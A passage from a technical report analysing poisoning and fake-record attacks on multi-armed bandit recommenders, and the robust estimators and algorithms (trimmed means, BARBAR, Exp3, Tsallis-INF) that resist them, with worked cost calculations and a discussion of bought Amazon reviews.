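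A test that stops once one arm looks clearly better is even easier to attack. With T = 100,000 and a standard deviation of 0.5, Garivier and colleagues' stopping rule ends the test after nine pulls of each arm if the attacker sets the target's rewards to 1 and its rival's to 0. The attacker therefore has to corrupt only 18 rounds (own calculation).

Lykouris and colleagues had already noted a similar weakness in active arm elimination, which tries the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops any that look clearly inferior. Corrupting the first O(log T) rounds can make it drop the best arm, and it then never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. If the margin of error for an arm tried n times is √(log T/n), then with two arms and T = 50,000, false rewards of 0 for the better arm and 1 for the worse one eliminate the better arm after 88 rounds (own calculation).

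### Comparing the budget with an observing attacker's

The 100 rounds in the UCB experiment are the number of rounds corrupted, while most budgets for attackers who can see the choices limit the total size of the reward changes. The table compares three attacks on the same UCB learner, again with means of 0.9 and 0.8 and T = 50,000 (own calculations).

| Attacker | Rounds attacked | Expected total change to the rewards received | Last intervention |
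| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-observing, rewards between 0 and 1 | 100 | 42 | Round 100 |
| Observing, rewards between 0 and 1 | 17 | 15 | Around round 21,700 |
| Observing, any real reward | 1 | 3.4 | First pull of the better arm |

The non-observing attacker sets both arms' rewards for 100 rounds, but this changes the received rewards by only 42 in total, because the learner receives only one arm's reward per round and some of the honest rewards already had the desired value. An observing attacker limited to the same reward range sets the better arm's reward to 0 each of the 17 times the learner pulls it. The total change is smaller, but this attacker has to remain in place for more than 20,000 rounds. An attacker who can record any number needs to change only one reward, to about −2.5.

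Lykouris and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, measure the size of an attack by adding up the largest change to any arm's reward in each round. By this measure, the 100-round attack has an expected total of about 94, because in about six of the rounds all the honest rewards already equal the false ones (own calculation).

The choice of measure also affects what a defence can guarantee. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) compares two measures for linear bandits with d features. If the budget C is the total change to the rewards of the chosen actions, the unavoidable regret includes a term of order d·C. If the budget is instead the sum of the largest change to any action's reward in each round, the corresponding term is √d times that budget. The second budget is never smaller than the first for the same attack, so its lower multiplier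 does not by itself mean that a learner is more robust.

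## Bounded rewards and false records

The most efficient attacks on UCB record a reward far outside the normal range or replace genuine feedback. Someone trying to raise a restaurant's ranking on a recommendation site can usually do neither, because the site accepts only ratings from one to five stars and the attacker can only open accounts and add ratings. The genuine ratings stay in the log, and more arrive every day.

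Limiting the range of rewards is enough to make poisoning harder. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, an attacker can no longer rely on one extreme reward and instead needs about 9σ²·log T/μ² zeros to hold a rival's UCB index below the target's true mean μ. The argument is the same as for Xu and colleagues' three-phase attack. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) proves a lower bound of the same order for an attacker who sees each pull. With bounded rewards, UCB suffers linear regret only if the total contamination is at least of order log T.

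### Why promotion fades and suppression lasts

In one example, UCB uses the 3σ bonus with σ = 0.5, and two arms have 1,000 genuine records each. The rival's mean is 0.6, the target's is 0.4, and the attacker can add 2,000 false records. If the attacker makes them all 1s for the target, its mean rises to 0.8. The learner then pulls the target, but the new genuine rewards average 0.4 and dilute the false ones. After about 1,400 pulls, the learner goes back to the rival.

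If the attacker instead adds 2,000 zeros to the rival's record, the rival's mean drops to 0.2. The learner then stops pulling the rival, so it collects no genuine rewards that would correct the mean. The rival would need more than 10²³ rounds to regain the lead. The calculations for both cases are this report's own and leave out noise.

Suppression has drawbacks too. The attacker has to repeat it for every rival, while promotion lifts the target above all of them at once. A rival's mean also cannot fall below the lowest permitted reward, so if the target's mean is close to that floor, suppression can push a rival only slightly below the target. On a real site, people also rate items they found without a recommendation, and those ratings slowly correct a suppressed item's record.

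### Arms that inflate their own rewards

Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, study bandits in which attackers can only promote arms. Each arm is a business that wants as many pulls as possible. When the learner pulls arm i, the arm can add any amount to its own reward, as a restaurant might by giving a customer a free dish, provided that the absolute changes total at most a budget Bᵢ. No arm can change another arm's rewards.

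For UCB, they prove that the expected number of pulls of an inferior arm i is at most

max{3Bᵢ/Δᵢ, 81σ²·log T/Δᵢ²} + 3

where Δᵢ is the arm's true gap. Multiplying by Δᵢ shows that the arm adds at most about 3Bᵢ to the regret, or the usual log T term if that is larger. Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy with exploration falling like 1/t have bounds of the same form.

The reason is that later pulls dilute the manipulation. An arm that adds its whole budget B to one reward raises its empirical mean by B/n after n pulls. This increase covers the gap Δ until n reaches B/Δ. The learner loses Δ on each of those pulls, or about B in total (own derivation). The factor of 3 comes from the proof.

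Against UCB, using the whole budget at the first pull is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other whatever the rival arms do. This holds even though an early burst of pulls also uses up the arm's exploration bonus. If rewards have a maximum, the best strategy is to raise each reward to that maximum until the budget runs out. When every arm uses its budget all at once, the regret is at least of order B, so the upper bound has the right order. Simulations with three arms and 10,000 rounds also showed regret rising roughly in proportion to the budget. Giving the best arm a budget as well made little difference, since the added reward is small compared with its many genuine rewards.

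This is consistent with the attacks that take control of UCB with a total change of order log T, because those attacks lower the best arm's rewards, which nobody can do in Feng and colleagues' model. Their upper bound holds even if a single adversary controls all the other arms and can lower their rewards as well as raise them, because the best arm's record stays accurate and the learner keeps comparing the others with it. To get nearly all of a million pulls for an arm with a gap of 0.1, the adversary would need a budget of at least about 33,000 (own calculation from the bound).

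The result therefore protects a site only if outsiders cannot add bad records for the best item. The model covers a restaurant that offers free desserts, but not a competitor who posts one-star reviews under false names.

Other research on strategic arms mostly concerns arms that keep part of their reward. *Strategic Arms with Side Communication Prevail Over Low-Regret MAB Algorithms* (2024) describes an equilibrium in which colluding arms share the pulls about equally, whichever low-regret algorithm the learner uses. Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet (2025), in *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting*, design a mechanism with an equilibrium in which arms report truthfully. The mechanism gives the learner the second-highest true mean, with regret of order log T/Δ. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (2023) bounds the regret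 of a rule called UCB-S under every Nash equilibrium among the arms. In all three papers, the learner has to deal with the arms' incentives, and nobody is trying to get one particular arm pulled in nearly every round.

### Adding false records while the learner runs

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025) lets the attacker add valid records for any arm at any time, but not alter genuine ones. The main attack on UCB waits until a rival has had log T/δ₀² genuine pulls, where δ₀ is a number that the attacker picks. The attacker then adds enough records with the lowest permitted reward to bring the rival's mean down to

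ℓ = target's mean − 2β − 3σδ₀

where β is the margin for noise from Jun and colleagues' attack, evaluated at the target's number of pulls. According to the paper's suppression lemma, UCB does not pull a rival with N records and a mean of at most ℓ again before round exp(N·δ₀²). Since N is at least log T/δ₀², that is the end of the run. If the lowest reward is 0 and the rival's mean is x̄, the attacker needs N·(x̄ − ℓ)/ℓ false records.

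The bounded range limits δ₀ because ℓ must stay above 0. One version of the paper proposes letting δ₀ grow like √(log T), which would reduce the attack cost to order √(log T). That works with unbounded rewards, but with bounded ones ℓ eventually becomes negative, so δ₀ must stay below a constant and the cost is of order log T (own observation).

The paper's formal assumption is also far too strict for ratings, because it uses the noise margin after a single pull. With σ = 0.5, ten arms and δ = 0.05, the target's mean would have to exceed 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack only requires ℓ > 0 when it starts, which takes at least about 130 genuine pulls of the target if the target's mean is 0.5 (own calculations).

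With ten arms, a million rounds, a target mean of 0.5 and rival means of 0.6, the best choice of δ₀ gives about 690 false records per rival, or 6,200 in all, even without the noise margin (own calculation). The attacker could use fewer by starting earlier, because the false zeros have to outweigh the genuine rewards that each rival accumulates while the attacker waits.

Posting hundreds of bad reviews at once would look suspicious, so the paper also gives a periodic attack. The attacker adds at most f records at a time and waits at least R rounds before adding more for the same arm. A lemma states that the learner won't pull the rival during the wait, but its proof requires the first batch alone to push the rival's index below the target's. If the rival has 400 genuine records with a mean of 0.6 and the target's mean is 0.5, the first batch must contain more than 80 zeros, even without noise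 or bonuses (own calculation). If f were 5, the lemma wouldn't apply, and the learner could keep collecting genuine rewards from the rival between batches.

The periodic attack may still work in practice. In simulations with ten films from the MovieLens rating data, 100,000 rounds and a limit of five records per batch, UCB chose the target in nearly all rounds after some early exploration. The periodic attack injected about as much false data as the simultaneous one, or less.

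A simulation with Thompson sampling gives a much smaller number of false records, but it is a misleading guide to rating sites. The arms had means from 0.9 down to 0.45, the worst arm was the target, and T was a million. With an average of 17.65 false records, the target received 99.99% of the pulls, while a simpler heuristic with the same number of false records got it 0.01%. When the attack begins, each rival has 14 genuine records, and it would take about 70 false rewards of 0 to lower the averages of all nine rivals to the target's. The simulation must therefore have allowed false rewards well below 0 (own calculation).

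### Poisoning the log before launch

In *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026), Zeng and colleagues study the attack mentioned earlier, in which the attacker adds false records to the log only before the learner starts. The attacker wants UCB to pull the target in every later round, and the attack is measured by the number of false records it uses.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose first that the target's true mean is close to 0. The attacker chooses a level z and keeps the target's mean above it and every rival's index roughly at or below it. For the target, about T genuine rewards near 0 will dilute the false 1s, so the attacker needs about zT of them. For each rival, the attacker adds zeros until the exploration bonus is no larger than z, which takes about 9σ²·log T/z² records. The total is

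z·T + (K − 1)·9σ²·log T/z²

A higher z means more promotion but less suppression. Raising z by 1% adds 1% to the first term and takes about 2% off the second. At the cheapest z these two changes cancel, so the first term must be twice the second. Two thirds of the false records therefore go to the target and one third to all the rivals together. Substituting the best z gives

Λ = 3·(9σ²·(K − 1)·T²·log T/4)^(1/3)

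which has the order T^(2/3)·(K·log T)^(1/3) given earlier. Zeng and colleagues prove that when the target's mean is close enough to the floor, no successful attack can cost less than this to leading order, except with small probability. They also prove that any attack with this cost must split its records 2:1. Earlier attacks mostly worked by suppression, so this is a new result: near the floor, an attacker who wants the lowest cost has to use promotion as well.

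If the target arm's mean μ is well above the floor, its genuine rewards keep its empirical mean high without tampering. The attacker can then set z to about μ and only suppress the other arms, which takes an attack budget of order K·log T/μ². The lower bound has the same form.

These proofs require the target to win every online round, or to lose few rounds compared with Λ. A weaker version, in which promotion must account for some fixed share of the cost, allows losses of the same order as Λ. An attacker who needs only T − o(T) pulls might accept more losses, and the bounds don't then rule out a lower-cost attack.

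### How cheap is the attack?

The table (own calculations) applies their full construction to a case with ten arms, a million rounds, σ = 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1. It assumes that the attacker knows the target's true mean and that the genuine log is negligible.

| Target's true mean | False 1s for the target | False 0s for the nine rivals | Total | Share of all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
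| 0.5 | 1 | 1,098 | about 1,100 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 6,624 | about 6,600 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 25,101 | about 25,100 | 2.5% |
| 0.05 | 35,314 | 36,153 | about 71,500 | 7% |
| 0 | 89,804 | 36,153 | about 126,000 | 13% |

The leading-order formula Λ gives about 124,000 for the last row. The full construction needs slightly more because each false 1 raises the target's mean by less as that mean rises. By either count, the attack needs more than a hundred times as many false records near the bottom of the reward scale as in the middle. The attack switches from suppression to promotion at z = 0.082, so an article that 5% of visitors click is already in the range that requires many more false records.

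Both costs are sublinear in T, which is what papers on these attacks usually mean when they call an attack cheap. That description is fair for a mean of 0.5, but for a mean near the floor, an attacker would have to fake about one record for every seven genuine ones. This share falls slowly as the run gets longer, like T^(−1/3) apart from a logarithmic factor. With a billion rounds, it would be 1.4%, or 14 million false records (own calculation).

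The figure of 1,100 also depends on what the attacker knows. Zeng and colleagues' construction uses a lower confidence bound on the target's mean, computed from the genuine log. With five genuine records, that bound is 0 whatever their values, so the attacker prepares for the worst case and adds about 126,000 records. The attacker would need about 200 genuine records with a mean of 0.5 before the bound was high enough to make promotion unnecessary (own calculations with δ = 0.05).

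The attacker also needs more false records when the rivals are established. Suppose each of the nine rivals already has 10,000 genuine ratings with a mean of 0.8. With a target known to have a mean of 0.5, the same formula gives about 65,000 false records instead of 1,100, nearly all of them needed to offset the genuine ratings (own calculation). Zeng and colleagues assume a small genuine log in their theorems and leave the effect of a larger one as an open question. They point out that more genuine records make a mean harder to shift but also shrink the bonus that the attacker has to overcome.

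### Other learners and the suppression-bounded class

The two papers on false records define a broad class of algorithms, called suppression-bounded, that their attacks cover. If an arm's empirical mean stays below the highest empirical mean in every later round, a suppression-bounded algorithm pulls that arm at most B more times with probability at least 1 − δ. Any algorithm satisfies this with B = T, so the definition is useful only when B is much smaller than T.

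The attack on this class gives each rival enough false records of the lowest possible reward to outweigh both its existing records and up to B further genuine ones. The learner can then choose the rival B times without the rival's mean recovering. If A is the number of existing records plus B, summed over all rivals, poisoning the log before launch takes on the order of K + √(T·A) false records, even if the target's mean is the lowest possible reward.

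Epsilon-greedy belongs to this class because it pulls an arm with a lower empirical mean only in exploration rounds. If the exploration rate falls like 1/t, B is of order log T. Explore-then-commit also belongs to the class, with B equal to the number of test pulls that remain (own observation).

The definition works for UCB only if the attacker also guarantees a gap, g, between the poisoned means. *Practical Adversarial Attacks* gives UCB a limit of about 9σ²·log T/g², but the definition requires only that the arm be behind by any amount. If g can shrink towards zero, there is no useful limit, because UCB pulls arms with nearly equal means about equally often. If B were of order log T regardless of the gap, the general attack on UCB would need only about √(T·K·log T) records near the floor, which is below the lower bound of T^(2/3) (own derivation).

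When a gap is guaranteed, the class includes some rules that Xu and colleagues' definition of mean-based algorithms excludes. UCB-Tuned, for example, uses the sample variance, but its bonus is at most √(log t/(4n)), so it soon stops choosing an arm whose empirical mean trails by a fixed amount. A rule that ranks arms by their medians need not belong to the class, because the arm with the lower mean can have the higher median (own observations).

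The best way to divide the false records also depends on the learner. Near the floor, the split is 2:1 for Thompson sampling, as it is for UCB, because the spread of its draws shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The split is 1:1 for epsilon-greedy. False records cannot reduce its exploration, so the attacker adds zeros only to keep the rival's mean low, and the number needed falls as 1/z instead of 1/z². With exploration probability K/t, ten arms, a million rounds and a target mean of 0, attacking epsilon-greedy takes about 31,000 false records (own calculation), about a quarter of UCB's figure. However, UCB takes less tampering to attack when the attacker sees each pull and can record any reward.

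### The MovieLens experiment

Zeng and colleagues tested their attack on simulated learners built from the MovieLens-25M data. Each film was an arm that gave a reward of 1 if a rating drawn at random from its ratings was at least four stars, and 0 otherwise. The target was *Glitter*, which had the lowest rate of positive ratings, 11 out of 669 (1.6%). The other arms were the most frequently rated films. Each film started with five genuine ratings.

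UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after launch, in every repeat and for every horizon and number of films tested. As the horizon grew, the number of false ratings approached Λ and the target's share approached two thirds. The theorems only describe large T, so these results are evidence that they also apply at realistic sizes.

For comparison, Zeng and colleagues ran an attacker who sees every choice and sets every rival's reward to 0 but leaves *Glitter*'s rewards unchanged. After a million rounds, the learner was still choosing other films nearly half the time. The UCB formula predicts this. With the rivals' rewards at 0 and *Glitter*'s at 1.6%, the indices balance when the nine rivals together have about 48% of the pulls (own calculation). A million rounds are too few to separate rewards this close.

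The experiment gives little evidence about whether anyone could do this to a real film site. For ten films and a million rounds, the formulas require about 90,000 favourable ratings for a film that has 669 genuine ones (own calculation). The simulated learner accepts them all, and Zeng and colleagues leave filtering and auditing the starting log to future work.

### Bought reviews

People do buy false records in large numbers. Zeng and colleagues take their main example from *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2022. Sellers on Amazon recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund the purchase price in exchange for a five-star review, sometimes with a commission on top. In a test on Amazon's home and kitchen category, which had 65,000 products and 11 million reviews, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues flagged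 the sellers of about 1,500 products as likely buyers of fake reviews, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

A later estimate is higher, though it counts reviews instead of products. Overgoor and Tosyali, in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, look for groups of reviewers whose activity suggests coordinated recruitment. In a collection of Amazon reviews from 2023, about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchasers came from these groups. As a check, they examined the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, and 87% were for products that had also appeared in recruitment campaigns on Facebook. A review from one of these groups is not necessarily false, so one in eight is best read as an estimate of exposure to such campaigns.

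Fake reviews could plausibly affect ranking, because platforms like Amazon use product ratings in their search rankings, as Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021) note in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don’t — Work*. But a ranking that uses ratings need not be a bandit algorithm, and none of these studies reports an attack on a deployed bandit algorithm. Sellers would have a reason to buy reviews even if the ranking ignored them, because customers read them.

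Zeng and colleagues say they emphasise the target because sellers buy praise for their own products, but under their theorem promotion is the better choice only for a target near the bottom of the scale. For a product with a mean in the middle, the smallest attack on UCB in the table uses 1,099 false records and puts all but one of them on competitors. Sellers who buy five-star reviews for a moderately good product are therefore not using the attack on UCB that needs the fewest false records. They may find favourable reviews easier to obtain, or they may want to persuade customers.

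In the models, every false record is also equally easy to add, and there is no risk of detection. Amazon says that more than 12,000 of its employees look for fraud, according to RIT's *Saunders College professors co-author study on detecting fake Amazon reviews*. They might miss an attacker who needs 1,100 records spread over nine competitors, but would probably notice one who needs 90,000 favourable reviews for a product that almost nobody likes.

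## Which algorithms resist, and against which attackers

Designers have tried to protect bandit algorithms by replacing the mean with an estimator that ignores extreme rewards, enlarging the exploration bonus, choosing arms at random, or limiting how long old data can influence the learner. Each defense stops certain attacks, but others still work with almost as little change to the rewards as before. Several defenses fail once the attacker can see which arm the learner pulls.

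### Medians and trimmed means

One extreme reward can move a mean by any amount, so the obvious fix is an estimator that ignores extremes, such as the median or the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the lowest and highest rewards and averages the rest.

Suppose an arm has 100 rewards, all equal to 0.6, and an attacker wants to lower its estimate to 0.4. The table gives the smallest attack of each kind (own calculations). The trimmed mean drops 10% of the rewards at each end. The median here is the upper of the two middle values when the number of rewards is even. If it were the average of those two values, as in most software, the attacker would need one fewer poisoned reward.

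| Estimator | Rewards altered, any value allowed | Rewards altered, values between 0 and 1 | False zeros added | Smallest total change to existing rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1 | 34 | 50 | 20 |
| Trimmed mean | 11 | 37 | 58 | 18 |
| Median | 51 | 51 | 101 | 10.2 |

If the system accepts any number, an attacker can bring the mean down to 0.4 with a single reward of −19.4, but needs 51 false rewards to do the same to the median. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker needs 34 false rewards to move the mean and still needs 51 to move the median. However, the median takes less total change to move. The attacker can lower 51 rewards by 0.2 each and leave the other 49 alone, which is about half the total change needed to move the mean. Robust estimators therefore protect against a few large changes, but not against many small ones.

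Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019), in *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning*, replaced the mean in UCB with the median. According to *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Niss and Tewari, 2019), their guarantee covers normally distributed rewards and requires the false rewards to be bounded, though the learner need not know the bound. The median suits normally distributed rewards because it equals their mean. With clicks, the median is 0 for every article that fewer than half of the visitors click, so it cannot rank the articles on a news site. Trimming has a similar problem, since cutting the top 10% from records with click rates of 10% and 5% removes every click (own observation).

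Niss and Tewari allow a powerful attacker, who sees each pull, knows all past and future rewards, and can record any number. The restriction is that at every point in the run, at most a share ε of each arm's recorded rewards may be false. Their learner adds this bonus to a trimmed mean:

(σ/(1 − 2α))·√(4·log t/Nₐ)

where α is the share trimmed at each end and must be at least ε. A second version uses the shorth mean, which is the average over the shortest interval that contains a share 1 − α of the rewards. This works better when the false rewards all lie on one side and are not far from the true ones. Both versions have regret of order √(KT·log T), the same worst-case order as UCB1 without an attacker.

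The proof for the trimmed mean requires

α ≤ Δ/(4·(Δ + 4σ·√(6·log T)))

where Δ is the smallest gap. With Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and T = 50,000, α can be at most 0.3%, so no arm may receive a false reward before its 327th pull (own calculation). The attacks in the earlier sections do most of their work long before that, when false rewards can make up most or all of an arm's record. The assumption therefore excludes them.

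The assumption does not hold in Xu and colleagues' attack, where the better arm's mean, median and trimmed mean are all 0 after 17 zeros in a row. Trimming 5% at each end raises the number of zeros the attacker needs from 17 to about 20, mainly because the bonus is larger. A median would make recovery harder, because it stays at 0 until there are at least as many honest rewards as false ones, whereas a mean starts to rise with the first honest reward (own calculations).

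In Niss and Tewari's simulations, which had five arms and 1,000 rounds, randomly contaminating 5% or 10% of the rewards had little effect on the robust versions of UCB. When the attacker placed the false rewards at the start of the run instead, every algorithm they tested did badly. They leave defending against this attack in short runs as an open problem.

They also point out that if the attacker can falsify a larger share of the rewards than the gap between the two best arms, no estimator can tell those arms apart, even with unlimited data. On the news site, an attacker who erases half of A's clicks changes the recorded result of only 5% of A's showings, but this makes A look exactly like B.

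Later work mostly studies contamination that doesn't react to the learner. In *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu and Maillard, 2022), each reward is false with a fixed probability below one half, and a false reward can take any value but does not depend on the history. The paper's algorithm, HuberUCB, uses an estimator that acts like a mean for rewards near the centre but limits the influence of distant ones. Its regret is close to a lower bound for this setting, which is higher than the bound for uncorrupted rewards. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) also gives upper and lower bounds on regret under unbounded stochastic corruption. *Robust Stochastic Bandit Algorithms under Probabilistic Unbounded Adversarial Attack* (2020) proposes two median-based algorithms for attacks that occur with some probability and can be any size.

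These models suit faulty sensors and careless survey answers. Niss and Tewari cite estimates that between 2% and 30% of paid online participants give low-quality responses even after screening. The models do not suit a poisoner who can choose to falsify an arm's first 17 rewards.

*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) adapts medians to ranked lists in the cascading bandit model, where the user reads down the list and clicks the first attractive item. The learner splits an item's record into blocks, takes the median of each block and averages the medians. It then corrects the average for the difference between the expected median and the true mean. This makes medians usable on clicks, but inefficient at low click rates. With blocks of three and a click rate of 5%, the median is 1 in only 0.7% of blocks. The corrected estimate is then 2.4 times as noisy as an ordinary mean, as if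 the learner had discarded four fifths of its data. An attacker who can see the blocks could also add a false click to a block with one genuine click, which moves the corrected estimate about ten times as far as the same click would move a mean (own calculations).

### Widening the bonus for a known budget

A learner can also keep the mean and add the term C/n from earlier, which covers the largest bias that a total change of C can cause in the mean of n rewards. For active arm elimination, Lykouris and colleagues set the margin of error to

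√(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then never eliminates the best arm. It eliminates an inferior arm once both terms are small compared with the gap Δ. The second term falls to Δ after C/Δ pulls, and each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the protection increases the regret by about C for each inferior arm.

The argument depends only on the total change to the recorded rewards, so it holds whether or not the attacker sees which arms the algorithm pulls. It also covers false records between 0 and 1, since m of them among n records shift the mean by at most m/n (own observation).

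UCB can use the same term. The table below applies it to Xu and colleagues' experiment, in which the mean rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, T is 50,000 and the attacker corrupts 100 rounds (own calculations, without noise).

| Learner | Pulls of the worse arm, no attack | Pulls of the worse arm, attacked | Expected loss, no attack | Expected loss, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCB | 820 | 49,983 | 80 | 5,000 |
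| UCB with C = 100 in the bonus | 2,160 | 2,110 | 216 | 211 |

The wider bonus defeats the attack completely, but it makes the learner perform worse whether or not anyone attacks. The designer must also estimate the attacker's budget, C, well. If the bonus allows for a budget of only 10, the same attack still works, though the attacker needs 38 zeros for the better arm instead of 17. If the designer assumes a budget of 5,000, the learner never collects enough data to prefer either arm (own calculations).

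The smallest attack on ten arms in the previous section added about 1,100 false records before a run of a million rounds. A learner prepared for that many false records would incur about 1,100 in additional regret on each of the nine inferior arms, or 9,900 in total. If the gaps were 0.1, a successful attack would cause nearly 100,000 in regret (own calculations).

In 2019, Niss and Tewari listed a robust version of Thompson sampling as an open question. If the attack budget C is known, the same remedy should work for Thompson sampling, because the learner can add C/n to each arm's random draw. With this change, the learner in Xu and colleagues' experiment would soon try the better arm again (own observation).

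### Layers and epochs

A designer who doesn't know C can use randomness to dilute the corruption. Lykouris and colleagues explain the idea with two copies of active arm elimination, one fast and one slow. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise, and each copy is updated only with rewards from its own rounds. A non-observing attacker cannot tell which copy will receive a false reward, so the slow copy's expected corruption is only about 1, which a slightly wider margin of error can account for. Whenever the slow copy eliminates an arm, the fast copy drops it too.

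The full algorithm has about log T layers and uses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so some layer is slow enough for any budget. For 100 corrupted rounds this is layer 7, which receives on average 0.8 of them (own calculation). The learner doesn't need to know C, and its regret is at most of order

Σₐ (K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T)·log(KT/δ)/Δₐ

When C is 0, this bound exceeds UCB's usual regret by a factor of log T. When C is large, the bound multiplies the ordinary regret by the budget instead of adding the budget to it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, K·C/Δ is 2,000, and including the logarithms raises the bound far above 5,000, the most the learner can lose. Layer 7 would run in about 390 of the 50,000 rounds, too few to separate means of 0.9 and 0.8 (own calculations).

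Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replace the layers with epochs of increasing length. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works as follows:

1. At the start of an epoch, the learner has an estimated gap for each arm, based only on the previous epoch.
2. It plans a number of pulls for each arm in proportion to 1/(estimated gap)², so arms that look good get more.
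3. In each round of the epoch, it draws an arm at random with probabilities that match the plan.
4. At the end, it divides each arm's total reward by its planned number of pulls, uses these averages to estimate new gaps, and discards the old ones.

No arm is eliminated permanently. An arm that looked bad because of false rewards still gets some pulls in the next epoch, and if the rewards from those pulls are uncorrupted, its estimate recovers.

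The random order also limits how far the attacker can bias an average. Suppose the plan gives an arm 100 of an epoch's 10,000 rounds, and a non-observing attacker changes that arm's reward by 1 in each of 50 rounds. The learner pulls the arm in a given round with probability 1%, so it receives 0.5 altered rewards on average, which biases the mean of its 100 pulls by 0.005. An attacker who sees the pulls could make all 50 changes in rounds when the learner pulls the arm, for a bias of 0.5 (own calculation). In general, a non-observing attack produces a bias of about C/N, where N is the length of the epoch, however few pulls the arm has.

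The resulting regret is of order

K·C + Σₐ (log T/Δₐ)·log((K/δ)·log T)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The budget now adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. A rough argument explains the size of the first term. Corruption C in an epoch of N rounds shifts the estimated gaps by about C/N. The next epoch can be up to about 4K times as long, so acting on the wrong gaps costs on the order of K·C. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which BARBAR really does lose this much, and they leave open whether an algorithm that doesn't know C can avoid the factor K.

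BARBAR's constants make it impractical for short runs. With two arms, T = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the first epoch lasts about 17,400 rounds and the second would last about 69,800. The learner chooses both arms equally often in both epochs, so it never acts on what it has learned and loses about 2,500 with or without an attack (own calculation). Niss and Tewari left BARBAR out of their 1,000-round simulations for the same reason. An engineer could reduce the constants, but the proof would no longer apply.

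The layered algorithm and BARBAR both rank arms by averages, which are linear in the rewards, so linearity alone does not let a non-observing attacker take over a learner with little corruption. UCB is more vulnerable because it also keeps every reward forever and nearly stops sampling an arm with a bad record.

The protection depends on the attacker not knowing which copy makes each pull. An attacker could first make the fast copy eliminate the best arm, after which only the slow copy would pull it. An attacker who sees the pulls would then know that every pull of the best arm comes from the slow copy, and could use the entire remaining budget on those pulls (own observation).

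### Exp3 and Tsallis-INF

Exp3 needs no layers, even though its estimated total loss for each arm is also linear in the rewards. The estimate is linear because Exp3 only divides each observed loss by the probability with which it pulled the arm. It then chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(−η × estimated total loss), where η is the learning rate.

Suppose a non-observing attacker raises an arm's loss by c in one round. With probability p the learner pulls the arm and its estimate rises by an extra c/p; otherwise nothing changes. The expected effect is exactly c, however small p is, so one round's false loss has the same expected weight as one round's true loss. Under UCB, by contrast, old false rewards keep their full weight when an arm is rarely pulled, and the learner rarely collects new true rewards from it.

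In Xu and colleagues' attack, the first 34 rounds add the same expected loss to both arms. The next 66 rounds give the target arm a lead of 66 in cumulative loss. Unpoisoned losses then favour the better arm by 0.1 per round, so that arm regains the lead after about 660 more rounds. Exp3 also reacts slowly. With a standard learning rate of √(2·log K/(K·T)), or 0.0037, it still chooses the better arm with probability 44% when the attack ends. The attack raises its expected loss over the whole run from about 186 to about 226, a far smaller increase than UCB's (own calculations, without noise in the estimates).

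This robustness follows from Exp3's general guarantee that its regret is of order √T for any losses between 0 and 1 that are fixed before each draw, including losses an attacker has altered. Measuring regret on the original losses instead changes it by at most 2C, where C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's loss. Regret on the original losses is therefore of order √T + C (own derivation).

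Exp3's regret is of order √T even on clean data, which UCB avoids when the gaps are large. Tsallis-INF, an algorithm by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin, has regret of order log T on clean stochastic rewards and √T on arbitrary losses. It uses the same estimated totals as Exp3, but the probability of choosing an inferior arm falls more gradually, roughly as the inverse square of the arm's estimated disadvantage.

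Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2019 that algorithms with guarantees for both extremes could not adapt to rewards that are only slightly corrupted. For Tsallis-INF, a short argument shows that they can. Take two arms, and let pₜ be the probability of choosing the worse one in round t. The analysis of the algorithm bounds its regret by a constant b times Σₜ √(pₜ/t). Corruption changes the regret by at most 2C, so

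Δ·Σₜ pₜ ≤ b·Σₜ √(pₜ/t) + 2C

Each term b·√(pₜ/t) is at most Δ·pₜ/2 + b²/(2Δt). Substituting this and solving for the regret gives at most about b²·log T/Δ + 4C (own derivation). The learner doesn't need to know C for this bound to hold.

In Niss and Tewari's simulations, Tsallis-INF did worse than the UCB rules on clean data, and contamination spread over the run hurt it more than it hurt the robust versions of UCB. But when the false rewards came first, only Tsallis-INF and a related algorithm showed some recovery. Their estimates should recover in this case, because a burst of false rewards loses influence as honest rounds accumulate.

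An attacker who observes which arm the learner pulls can shift the same estimates much further with the same total change to the losses. This attacker changes a loss by c only when the learner pulls the arm, which happens with probability p. The expected change per round is therefore p·c, but the expected effect on the estimate is still c. When p is 1%, each unit of expected change to the losses shifts the estimate by an expected 100 units (own calculation). As the arm becomes less likely to be pulled, the attacker needs smaller expected changes to keep it suppressed. Ma and Zhou's attacks succeed against any learner of this type while keeping the total change sublinear.

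### What seeing the pull is worth

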